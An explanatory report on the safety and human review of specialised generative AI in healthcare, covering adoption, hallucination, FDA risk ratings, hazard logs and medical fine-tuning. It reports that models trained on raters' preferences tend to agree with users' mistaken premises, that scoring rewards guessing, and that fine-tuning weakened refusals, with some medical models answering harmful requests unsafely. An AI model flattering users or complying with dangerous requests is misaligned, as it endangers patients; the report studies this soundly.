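# Safety and human review of specialised generative AI in healthcare

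## What specialised generative systems are and how their errors harm patients

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound in response to an instruction. In hospitals and clinics it mostly produces text, such as draft notes and letters, answers to clinicians' questions about drugs and diseases, and replies to patients. Some of these products use the same models that the public uses. Others are labelled as medical because their makers have trained them on medical data, connected them to medical sources or limited them to one task. Each system needs testing on each task to establish whether the medical label makes it safer and whether a clinician's review prevents the remaining errors from causing harm. Buyers often assume both, and testing these assumptions is hard without knowing how the systems work and how they fail.

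### How widely clinicians use them

The typical documentation tool is the ambient scribe, which records a visit through a microphone in the room and drafts a note for the doctor to review before it enters the medical record. One supplier, Abridge, handles more than 100 million conversations a year, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) counted 1,744 US hospitals with such a tool in June 2025, or 62.6% of those that use Epic, the country's largest supplier of electronic records. This count is generous because it includes every hospital whose parent health system had installed a scribe or was installing one. In Britain, around 40% of general practitioners reportedly use one, a figure that Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* repeats without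 giving a source.

Surveys of doctors show less use of AI than the headlines drawn from them suggest. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. It found that 72% had at least one AI tool in use, up from 48% in 2024; the headline figure of 81% also includes physicians who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. Physicians most often used AI to summarise research and standards of care (39%, up from 13% two years earlier). About 30% used it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% to document visits, charts or billing codes. Later figures are higher. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reported in November that 50% of primary care doctors in a West Health–Gallup survey had used AI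 to write clinical notes and 45% to record and transcribe visits, though having ever used AI is a looser test than currently using it. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported the same week that more than half of physicians use AI daily, according to a survey by Doximity, itself a vendor.

The best usage data for clinical questions comes from OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians from the medical literature. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analysed its logs in a study published in *JAMA* on 15 October 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions were the subject of 51.9% of physicians' queries; treatment and management accounted for 33.1%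 of queries and diagnosis for 13.9%. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, which also supplied the data. The logs are still more reliable than the company's own claims about its reach, which are an estimated 40% of physicians in Spichak (2026), *Generalist Versus Specialist*, and nearly 65% in Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*.

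Heavy use of these systems does not show that they benefit patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who studies medical AI at MIT, told Spichak that the evidence does not yet show that any of them improves patient outcomes.

### How a language model produces text, and why the text can be false

All these products use a language model, which writes text one fragment (a word or part of one) at a time. The model takes in the text so far, including the user's instruction, any documents supplied with it and whatever the model has already written, and computes a probability for every fragment that could come next. In an example from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), "tuna" is likely to be followed by "sandwich" or "salad". The software picks one of the likely fragments, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the text is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which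 developers run the model over an enormous body of writing and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more weight to the words that actually came next.

This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. "Kidney function had returned to normal by discharge" is a likely sentence in a hospital letter because doctors often write it, but whether it is true of a particular patient depends on a blood test. A test result in the record makes the correct sentence more likely. Without one, the usual sentence may still be the most likely, and it reads just as smoothly.

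Better training data would not remove the problem entirely. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* derives a minimum rate of false statements, usually called hallucinations, for models that predict text well. This minimum holds even in an idealised setting where the training text contains no factual errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models still hallucinate after later refinement because developers tune them to do well on tests, and most tests reward guessing. Suppose a test awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right earns an average of 0.2 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. If each wrong answer instead lost a point, guessing would average −0.6 points and abstaining would score higher. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change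 how established tests are scored, and think that adding tests for hallucination will achieve little.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two further explanations. One is a mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will fabricate on some possible inputs. The other is that models are trained on people's ratings of their answers, and raters prefer answers that agree with them, so the training favours agreement. A doctor who builds a mistaken diagnosis into a question may therefore get an answer that fits the mistake. However, there is evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, which a developer could in principle turn into a warning.

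A proof that errors must occur somewhere is of limited practical use to a hospital because it doesn't give the error rate for any particular task. Fabrications could appear in one discharge summary in ten or one in ten thousand, and only testing the system on discharge summaries will show which.

### General models, specialised systems and two senses of "narrow"

A general model is a language model built for many subjects and not retrained for medicine, such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. A specialised system is a generative product limited to medicine, or to one clinical task, through training, retrieval or rules.

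Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples from one field or task. A developer might train a general model on thousands of hospital records, each paired with the discharge summary that a doctor wrote from it. Retrieval can leave the model unchanged. Software searches a chosen collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model to answer from. OpenEvidence, for example, searches medical journals and treatment guidelines and links its answer to the studies it found. Fixed rules are ordinary program code around the model. A discharge tool might use them to copy the list of medicines directly from the prescribing system, so that the model writes only the narrative.

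Products combine these methods, and descriptions of the products are imprecise. Spichak describes OpenEvidence as a language model trained on medical literature, while Mint describes it as a search platform. Both may be right, but a buyer told only that it is "medical AI" would not know whether it is a trained model, a search platform or both.

Some people use "narrow" to mean a model trained on narrow data, such as medical text. Others mean a narrow permitted use, whatever the model behind it. A system can be narrow in one sense but not the other. For example, a hospital can restrict a broadly trained model to drafting discharge summaries and block every other request. OpenEvidence is close to the reverse. Its material is medical, but its users ask about the whole of medicine, often the parts they know least. TechTarget reports that about 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics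 and 73% of anaesthesiologists' queries lay outside anaesthesiology.

A generative system can be specialised by training it on medical data or by restricting its use, and these have different effects. Medical training changes what a model tends to write, but whether it makes the writing more accurate than a general model's is disputed. Restricting use limits which requests reach the model and which outputs leave it, so a hospital has less to test. A tool that only drafts discharge summaries can still fail badly, but staff can list most of the ways it might. A general model restricted in the same way has the same advantage. A good safety record for a tightly restricted tool is therefore weak evidence for the value of medical training, and a high score on medical exam questions is weak evidence that a medically trained model can safely answer anything a clinician types.

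### One hospital stay and a faulty draft

A hypothetical hospital uses a generative system to draft 20,000 discharge summaries a year. A hospital sends a discharge summary to a patient's general practitioner (GP) when the patient goes home. The summary covers the diagnosis, treatment, medicines and what still needs to be done, and it is often the GP's only account of the stay.

Mrs Ellis, also invented, is 68 and takes 15 mg of methotrexate once a week for rheumatoid arthritis. She arrives with pneumonia after five days of coughing. A blood test on the first day shows that her kidneys are working poorly. The doctors give her fluids and antibiotics and pause the methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system. Nobody repeats the kidney test. A chest CT scan confirms the pneumonia and shows a 9 mm nodule in the left lung, and the radiologist recommends another scan in three months. She goes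 home on the sixth day with a plan to restart methotrexate at her usual dose when the antibiotics end. The system then drafts her summary, most of which is correct.

| In the patient's record | In the draft | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Poor kidney function on day one; no later test | "Kidney function had returned to normal by discharge" | Fabrication |
| Methotrexate 15 mg once a week | Methotrexate 15 mg once a day | Inaccuracy |
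| Lung nodule; repeat scan in three months | Pneumonia only | Omission |
| Cough for five days | Cough for four days | Inaccuracy |

A fabrication is a statement that neither the patient's record nor the cited source supports. An omission is clinically important information missing from the output. An inaccuracy distorts something in the record, such as a dose or a date. Fabrications and inaccuracies overlap, since the record doesn't support a wrong dose either. Two careful people counting errors in the same drafts could therefore classify some of them differently.

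The methotrexate error can harm Mrs Ellis most directly. The GP's practice copies the new instruction into the repeat prescription. A pharmacist may well stop it, because daily methotrexate for arthritis is a notorious and sometimes fatal mistake. If nobody does, Mrs Ellis takes 105 mg a week instead of 15 mg. Her bone marrow can then fail to make enough blood cells, and an ordinary infection may kill her.

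The invented kidney result harms the patient because a GP who reads that her kidney function is normal has no reason to order a test. The body clears methotrexate through the kidneys, so if hers have not recovered, even the correct weekly dose can build up to a toxic level. Taking the drug daily adds to the build-up, so the two errors make each other worse.

Nothing happens to alert anyone to the missing nodule. Three months pass and nobody books the scan, because the hospital team believes it has handed the job to the GP, who never received it. The radiologist's report remains unread in the hospital's files. Most nodules of this kind turn out to be harmless, but if this one is an early cancer, Mrs Ellis loses the months in which a surgeon might have cured it.

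Nobody will treat her differently over one day of coughing, so a hospital can learn little from a count of all errors. The most important category is serious errors, which are fabrications, omissions or inaccuracies that could cause severe harm if acted on, and the draft contains three of them.

The same categories apply to systems that answer clinical questions, but the answer is compared with the cited source. If an answer gives a dose that the linked trial never tested, it contains a fabrication, even though the trial exists and the link works. The French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that the editorial published in *JAMA* alongside the OpenEvidence study warned that a reference does not guarantee a correct reading of the source or its relevance to the patient.

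### The clinician who reads the draft

Before a draft reaches the GP, it goes through clinician review, in which a qualified person checks the output and can change or reject it before it affects care. The catch rate is the share of serious errors that reviewers correct before release. If the doctor who reads Mrs Ellis's draft corrects the methotrexate dose but misses the other two serious errors, the GP still receives a dangerous document, and the catch rate for that summary is one in three.

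That outcome is plausible because the three errors take different work to catch. A doctor who knows the drug can spot daily methotrexate from the draft alone. To question the kidney sentence, the doctor must look for a test result and notice that there isn't one. The draft doesn't mention the nodule, so the doctor must open the CT report and read past the pneumonia to find it. The hospital sends out 20,000 summaries a year, or about 55 a day. Reading only the draft to see whether it makes sense will take far less time than checking it against the record, but it will miss more errors.

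Clinicians may also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, a doctor may have the single abnormal kidney result on the screen and still leave "returned to normal" in the letter. Experiments can measure how often this happens, but the pattern of use gives some reason for concern. *OpenEvidence* reports that, depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of physicians' questions to OpenEvidence fell outside their own field, where they have the least knowledge to help them recognise a wrong answer. Eastern Eye reports that Henrietta Hughes, a GP who worked on proposals for Britain's medical regulator, said doctors remain responsible for checking and correcting the notes that scribes produce. In the West Health–Gallup survey, 89% of clinicians had used AI for work in the past year and 20%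 had received any formal training in it.

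## Defining the task and rating its risk

A hospital can't count a system's errors until it has decided what the system should do. It records that decision in the intended use, a written statement of what the system does, for whom, on which patients and under whose supervision. A phrase such as "assists clinicians with documentation" is too broad to test because it covers discharge summaries, referral letters and death certificates, which can each go wrong in different ways.

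### Writing the intended use

For the hypothetical hospital's discharge tool, the statement might read:

The tool drafts a discharge summary for the patient's GP from the notes, test results, imaging reports and prescriptions of one hospital stay. A doctor who treated the patient checks the draft against the record, corrects it and signs it. The tool covers adults going home from medical and surgical wards, but not children, pregnant patients, deaths or transfers to another hospital. It does not take typed questions or suggest treatment. If the record lacks information needed under a heading, the draft reads "not found in the record". If the notes or prescriptions fail to load, the tool produces no draft and the doctor writes the summary.

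For Mrs Ellis, the sentence about gaps matters most. Under that rule, her draft would have read "kidney function at discharge: not found in the record", and her GP would have had a reason to order a test. Writing the rule down doesn't make a language model obey it, since the usual sentence may still be the most likely one. But testers can now check drafts against the rule and mark an invented kidney result as a breach, however plausible it sounds.

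The software should enforce the tool's exclusions. If the tool doesn't cover children, the program should check the patient's age and not start for a child, because a busy doctor on a children's ward is unlikely to reread the task definition. The hospital also has to keep enough staff time to write the summaries that the tool won't draft.

Developers who want to sell a system as a medical device may need a more detailed intended-use sentence. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues that this sentence now has to cover how independently the function acts and how bad a wrong answer would be. Innolitics is a consultancy that sells this kind of work, and the FDA discussion paper it draws on is not binding. But a hospital needs both facts to rate the risk, so it makes sense to write them down early.

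A careful statement of a product's task isn't enough to establish what the product does. The law firm Hall Render, in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), advises companies to look at realistic outputs and user interactions as well as their own claims. A tool "for drafting only" is giving treatment advice if it regularly adds a sentence on when to restart a drug and no doctor put that plan in the record.

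### Testing a bounded task, and how use outgrows it

Testers of conventional software run it on a representative sample of inputs and check the outputs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, doubts that this will work for generative products. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the agency's concern that these products can have such varied inputs and outputs that a workable sample may not represent them all.

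Discharge drafting is closer to the older kind of software. The hospital has records of thousands of past stays on the same wards, so it can run the tool on a sample and compare each draft with the record. Testing can't cover everything, because records vary widely and the software may produce different drafts from the same record. But the sample resembles the future work, and the hospital can check most statements in a draft against the record.

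In an open-ended conversation, each reply depends on everything before it. If a user could take the conversation in just ten directions at each turn, there would be 100,000 routes through five turns. Many of them end in a question that good doctors disagree on, so testers have no record to check the answer against.

These advantages last only while people use the tool as the statement describes. If the supplier adds a box for typed questions, a doctor may ask whether to restart methotrexate. If the hospital starts showing summaries in a patient app, patients will read text that the hospital tested for GPs. The product can also change while its use stays the same. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists changes to the model, prompts, retrieval and guardrails among the ways these devices can change.

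Conversational tools can drift from one task to another within a single exchange. A patient asks what long-acting insulin does, then mentions this morning's blood sugar, then asks how many units to take tonight. Each question follows naturally from the last, but the tool has gone from explaining a drug to setting a dose. A hospital can limit this drift by logging what people ask for and treating each new kind of request as a new task, with its own task statement and tests.

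### The FDA's two-axis matrix

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which includes a chart for rating the risk of a generative function. The agency describes the paper as a request for early input, not as guidance or a policy proposal. A hospital can still use the chart to compare products.

The horizontal axis shows how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives its four positions:

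- **Informational, non-directive:** the function reports something, such as a patient's risk of a future cardiovascular event.
- **Informational, action-directing:** it tells the reader what to do, for example to seek emergency care.
- **Action-taking, supervised:** it does something itself, such as prescribing a drug, while a health professional oversees it.
- **Action-taking, fully autonomous:** it acts alone.

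The vertical axis shows how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Rating the risk takes both axes. In the FDA's example, software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. Information can also rank high, as Innolitics reports that the FDA puts advice on adjusting basal insulin, the long-acting background dose, in the upper part of the chart.

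Most products a hospital might buy are not among the FDA's published examples, so below we use the FDA's axes to rate four typical systems ourselves.

| System | Activity | Harm from a wrong output | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge-note drafter | Mostly non-directive, but the medicines and follow-up lines direct the GP | Limited for the history, severe for a dose | Issuing prescriptions along with the note |
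| Question-answering tool for clinicians | Non-directive or action-directing, depending on the question | Limited to severe | Users asking about fields they don't know |
| Patient-message drafter | Action-directing whenever a reply contains advice | Limited for a booking, severe for chest pain | Sending replies without a clinician's check |
| Insulin adviser for patients | Action-directing | Severe | Changing the dose itself |

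Two of these systems cover much of the chart. A hospital should rate each function of a product separately, and rate an open-ended tool by the most dangerous question it will plausibly receive. This puts the question-answering tool near the insulin adviser, although most of its answers are harmless.

The patient-message drafter is the most disputed case. The FDA is considering a higher rating for patient-facing functions because patients may not know enough to recognise a wrong output, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to any presumption that such functions need a higher rating. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers, wants the rating to reflect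 the whole path from output to action, including any check by a qualified person. This is a reasonable test. The patient's lack of knowledge matters less if a nurse checks every reply and catches the errors, but the FDA's concern applies in full if the software sends replies directly.

Hall Render reports that the FDA judges how directive an output is by how specific, personal and action-oriented it is, and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. Messages about urgency can do harm by understating or overstating it. Telling a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday delays care, while sending everyone to the emergency department causes needless treatment and anxiety and eventually leads patients to stop trusting the advice.

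### What the matrix leaves open

The FDA hasn't said which functions count as medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a threshold question for developers. It adds that the FDA hasn't said what evidence each region of the chart would require, or how the regions relate to the existing device classes, which run from I (low risk) to III (high risk). The status of documentation tools is especially unclear. Innolitics thinks a scribe may fall outside device regulation, while Crowell & Moring tells makers of documentation tools that also generate clinical content to look again at whether their products fall outside it.

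Sources disagree on how many generative devices are on the US market. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any, but Innolitics points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics says UpDoc combines a language model for conversation with an underlying fixed protocol. The two sources may define a generative device differently, but neither account resolves the disagreement.

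Functions are also hard to place consistently. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the FDA gives no clear criteria for either axis, and it asks for worked examples. For instance, when a nurse presses "send" on a reply written by the message drafter, one assessor could say that the software informed her, and another that it acted under her supervision. The Chamber also fears that companies will design around the category lines instead of reducing risk if small differences in description lead to large differences in regulation.

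The most serious gap for a hospital is that neither axis measures how often a system is wrong. A discharge tool that makes a serious error in one draft in 100 has the same position on the chart as one that makes a serious error in one draft in 10,000. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the chart with the usual approach to device safety, which rates the probability and severity of harm. In her interpretation, harm becomes more probable as a function gains independence, because people oversee it less. That holds only if the people overseeing it catch errors, so a supervised system may be rated as lower risk because of a check that catches few of them.

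### The hazard log

A hazard log is a table with one row for each way a system could harm someone. Each row lists the hazard, its cause, the severity and likelihood of harm, the control meant to reduce the risk, and the risk that remains. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, takes the same approach but calls the collected records a risk management file. Two standards of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) explicitly require a hazard log. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it.

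The supplier and the hospital both need a log because they know different things. For example, the supplier knows that its model sometimes alters doses, while only the hospital knows that some of its scan reports sit in a separate system that the tool can't read. ISO published the third edition of its standard in 2019. Many NHS templates follow the 2018 editions of the two British standards, so a hospital should check whether newer editions have replaced them.

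Here are three example rows for the discharge tool. The ratings are invented, and in a real log they would be guesses until the hospital tested the tool.

| Hazard | Cause | Severity | Likelihood | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP receives a wrong dose | Model turns "weekly" into "daily" | Death | Medium | Program copies the medicines list from the prescribing system | Low, though the narrative may still mention a dose |
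| GP reads a result for a test that nobody did | Model fills a gap with the usual sentence | Death | Medium | Screen shows the dated result behind each statement | Medium, because the doctor must notice when there is none |
| GP never hears about a follow-up scan | The advice is deep in a long report | Late cancer diagnosis | Medium | Screen lists all recommended follow-up beside the draft | Medium, because the doctor must read the list |

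None of these rows lists "a doctor reviews the draft" as its control, because lowering each likelihood from medium to low on that basis would assume a catch rate that nobody had measured. ISO 14971 ranks controls that make the design itself safer first, followed by protective measures, then warnings and training. Copying the medicines list removes one source of wrong doses even when the doctor is in a hurry.

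Listing hazards in separate rows can also hide how they make each other worse, as Mrs Ellis's wrong dose and false kidney result do. So the log should have another row for the two combined.

### Setting a tolerance

A hospital needs a numerical limit on serious errors to decide whether to switch the tool on, because it can't decide from a rating of "low" or "medium". Suppose that 1% of the invented hospital's 20,000 yearly drafts, or 200, contain a serious error, and the hospital tolerates at most 10 such errors a year in released summaries. Its residual error rate, the share of released summaries that still contain a serious error, must then be no higher than 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

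If each faulty draft contains one serious error, the calculation is:

released errors = drafts × share with a serious error × (1 − catch rate)

10 = 20,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.95)

Clinicians must therefore catch 95% of the serious errors, or the tool must make fewer of them. If clinicians caught 80%, 40 errors a year would reach GPs, four times the limit of 10. To stay within the limit at that catch rate, the hospital would need a tool that makes serious errors in no more than 0.25% of drafts, or 50 a year. If clinicians caught half, the drafts could contain no more than 20 serious errors a year.

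Drafts with several errors are harder to make safe. Mrs Ellis's draft has three errors. If a doctor had a 95% chance of catching each one independently, the chance of catching all three would be about 86%.

The limit of 10 is the hospital's own judgement, and it should depend on how good the summaries are now. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA asks whether assessors should sometimes compare a device with the care that patients would get without it. A limit of 10 is a large improvement if the hospital's doctors, writing unaided, already send out 30 summaries a year with serious errors, but it allows the number to double if they send out five. The hospital can estimate its current number by checking a sample of summaries against the records before it installs the tool.

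## Fine-tuning a model on medical data

If a hospital can't count on its doctors to catch 95% of an AI system's serious errors, it needs a system that makes fewer of them. One option is to fine-tune a general model on medical examples, which often makes it better at medical tasks. But fine-tuning can also unintentionally damage the model's other abilities, and a different general model may perform better without any medical fine-tuning.

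### How the training works

The developer first collects examples that each pair an input with an approved output. For the discharge tool, the input would be the record of one past stay, and the output would be the summary a doctor signed. The developer then adds an instruction before each input, such as "Draft a discharge summary for the GP". Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, used this layout to train three small models on 9,502 medical examples, though these were exam questions and questions about research abstracts, not hospital notes.

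The software runs the model over each approved output one fragment at a time and records the probability the model gave to the actual next fragment. The penalty for that fragment, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. Suppose an approved summary reads "methotrexate 15 mg once a week". If the model gives "week" a probability of 0.6 after "once a", the loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. The loss would be 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.01.

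The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. For each weight, it calculates whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the average loss, and moves the weight a tiny step in that direction. Paramkusham's software took one step for every 32 examples and went through the medical set three times, for a total of about 900 steps. It kept the version with the lowest loss on examples held back from training.

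A low loss doesn't guarantee a safe summary, because the calculation gives every fragment equal weight. A model that gives "day" a much higher probability than the correct "week" can still have a low average loss if it predicts the other 400 fragments well. Training makes the model's text more like the approved text overall, so the developer has to check separately whether it has improved the words where a mistake would be dangerous.

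### Low-rank updates

Even a small language model has billions of weights, and adjusting all of them takes expensive hardware. Developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

A model stores its weights in large grids called matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 values. At rank 8, the developer trains two thin matrices instead: B, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them produces a full-sized grid of changes, which the software scales and adds to the original:

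new weights = original weights + scale × (B × A)

trained values = (4,096 × 8) + (8 × 4,096) = 65,536

65,536 ÷ 16,777,216 = 0.39%

Paramkusham applied rank-16 additions to some of each model's matrices and trained between 0.24% and 0.41% of the total parameters on a gaming graphics card. The developer can store the additions in a small file and remove them to recover the original model.

Training so few values can still change the model a great deal. Multiplying the two thin matrices gives an adjustment for every weight in the grid, so 65,536 trained values can alter all 16.8 million weights.

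### The safety case for fine-tuning

Medical shorthand is one reason to fine-tune. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the example of "abdominal pain with guarding" in *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support*. Guarding means the patient's muscles tense when a doctor presses on the abdomen, which can signal an emergency. A general model might treat the phrase much like "abdominal pain, non-specific". Training on a department's own triage notes and discharge summaries could teach a model the difference. It could also teach a consistent layout. If every draft lists follow-up scans under the same heading, a doctor can quickly see when that heading is empty.

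Training may also teach a model to report when information is missing. A developer could take past records, remove a test result from some of them, and replace that result in the matching summaries with "not found in the record". After training on enough of these pairs, the model should be more likely to write that phrase when a result is missing. The hospital would still have to test for this, because training makes the phrase more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

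Supporters also value the control a hospital gains by keeping the weights on its own computers. It can run the version it tested for as long as it likes, while the supplier of a hosted model can change or withdraw it. Patient records also stay on site. Wang and colleagues note that cloud-based tools often send sensitive information through outside servers, possibly in another country, and that Alberta's health service told its staff in August 2023 not to enter confidential information into unapproved AI programs. Kocaman (2025) makes a similar case in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* for a medical model with 8 billion weights, small enough for a hospital to run itself. Small models are also cheap to run, so a hospital can test one on thousands of past patient stays after every change.

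Most of these advantages come from running a small open model (one whose maker has published the weights) on the hospital's own computers. The hospital would get the same fixed version, privacy and cheap testing by running a general model this way, without fine-tuning. Medical training itself teaches the model the terminology and layout and makes it more likely to point out gaps, but clear instructions to a general model may achieve some of that.

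### What training can damage

A fine-tuned model learns from whatever the doctors signed, including their mistakes. If the hospital's doctors, writing unaided, send out 30 summaries a year with serious errors, a year of training pairs would include those 30 as correct examples.

Accurate summaries can also be bad training data. A doctor might phone the laboratory, hear that a kidney test is normal and write that in the summary, although the result never reaches the files that the tool reads. The training pair then contains a record with no kidney result and an approved summary that reports one. Many such pairs would train the model to supply normal results that aren't in its input, which is the fabrication in Mrs Ellis's draft. To prevent this, clinicians have to spend time checking the approved summaries against the inputs before training.

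A fine-tuned model also inherits the limits of the base model the developer started from. General models keep improving while the developer collects data, trains and tests. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) compared 61 models on medical tasks, only six of them medical models. They excluded the others as severely outdated and built on outdated base models.

Training on new examples can also overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Kocaman suggests that low-rank methods avoid this problem, but studies of refusals, described below, show that they don't always. Warner and colleagues found that smaller models and medically fine-tuned ones were more likely to fail to follow instructions about answer format, sometimes even when they chose the right answer. Such failures matter more in a hospital than in a quiz, because software that looks for "not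 found in the record" under a set heading could miss the warning if the model words it differently.

### Weaker refusals

Developers train general models to decline dangerous requests, but later training can weaken this behaviour even when every new example is harmless. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) attributes this finding to Qi and colleagues (2024) and cites their later work for a partial explanation: safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. If so, medical examples could easily weaken its effect, because nearly all of them begin by answering the question.

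Han and colleagues extended work on this issue to medicine in 2024 with MedSafetyBench, which tests models against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. According to Paramkusham's summary, publicly available medical models often failed to meet these standards. Researchers have since compared medical models with general ones more directly, with conflicting results.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest decline. The study put 1,100 high-risk medical questions to 15 models and used GPT-5, another language model, to judge the answers. A good answer would withhold dangerous details or direct the person to proper care. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the questions unsafely, compared with 61.2% for UltraMedical, a medical model from the same family. However, a different medical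 version of the same Llama model answered only 4.8% unsafely, so medical training doesn't necessarily destroy safe behaviour. The starting model may matter, because some developers begin with a raw model that has had no safety training and therefore has no refusals to preserve.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test with three-turn conversations, found smaller declines in safety in models whose base model is known. The general model Qwen3-8B had a safety score of 5.60, and II-Medical-8B, a medical model fine-tuned from it, scored 4.50. Between the general and medical models with 32 billion weights, the score fell from 6.40 to 4.85.

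Low-rank training does not reliably preserve a model's safeguards. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary low-rank training on harmless medical exam questions substantially weakened refusals. The paper promotes a modified method that protects refusals but slightly lowers accuracy on the new task. Paramkusham found smaller effects, which varied by model. After medical training, Gemma-2 2B complied with more of 200 harmful requests, an increase of about 10 percentage points, and did worse on a test of common false beliefs. Another model improved slightly on that test after legal and financial training.

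Obvious remedies can also fail. When Paramkusham mixed general safety examples into the training data, models that already had safety training complied with harmful requests more often, by almost 10 percentage points on average. Counting refusals was also harder than expected, because the software searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" and missed those with a curly apostrophe. This made one model appear to comply several times as often as it did, until Paramkusham found and corrected the error.

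Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, found no overall effect of medical training on safety. They gave language models control of a simulated hospital robot and issued 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. They compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts, and the medical model was safer in seven of the 14 pairs. On average, the medical models breached medical ethics 3.4 percentage points less often, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.451). UltraMedical, which did badly on the questions from Li and colleagues, was safer than its general counterpart in this test.

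These results may be compatible. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct handled nearly all of Li and colleagues' questions safely, so further training could make it much less safe. In the robot test, every Llama model breached medical ethics in more than 60% of cases, so there were fewer refusals for medical training to remove. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a model's safety score on one task will hold on another.

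Weaker refusals matter most for a tool that accepts typed questions. The discharge tool doesn't, and none of these studies measured whether a model that refuses less also invents more test results. But Paramkusham cites work by Betley and colleagues showing that training on a narrow set of examples can change a model's behaviour on subjects outside those examples. Anyone who fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat the general safety tests as well as the medical ones.

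### Comparing medical models with general ones

A supplier who says that a medical model "outperforms general AI" could mean that it beats its own base model or that it beats the best general model available. Comparing it with its base model isolates the effect of the medical training, because both started from the same weights, and there is fair evidence that medical models do better in this comparison. Beating the best general model would be a much better reason to buy a medical model, but there is little evidence that they do.

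Warner and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on base models. They assembled 30 public sets of medical tasks, including exam questions, calculations and corrections to clinical notes, and combined the results into a weighted average win rate. A gain of 0.04 in this rate doesn't mean four more correct answers in 100. The table shows win rates on the 19 sets whose answers software can check.

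| Medical model | Its base model | A general model of the same size or smaller |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B: 0.378 | Gemma 3 4B: 0.321 | Qwen3 4B: 0.483 |
| MedGemma 27B: 0.502 | Gemma 3 27B: 0.461 | Qwen3 14B: 0.544 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B: 0.552 | Qwen 2.5 32B: 0.500 | Qwen3 30B: 0.559 |

In every row, the medical model beats its base model but loses to another general model that is no larger. Numbers with a B give the model's size in billions of weights. The Qwen3 models in the last column write out their reasoning before they answer, which takes more computing time and probably explains part of their lead. Baichuan-M2 also does this but its base model doesn't, so its gain over the base model can't all be due to medical content.

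The best general model in the study, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had a win rate of 0.663, well above that of every medical model. The largest medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored slightly below its base model on checkable tasks (0.598 against 0.603) but above it on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516). Warner and colleagues give inconsistent figures for another medical model, AntAngelMed. The text reports a gain over the base model from 0.517 to 0.552, but the table shows the two almost level, at 0.487 and 0.489.

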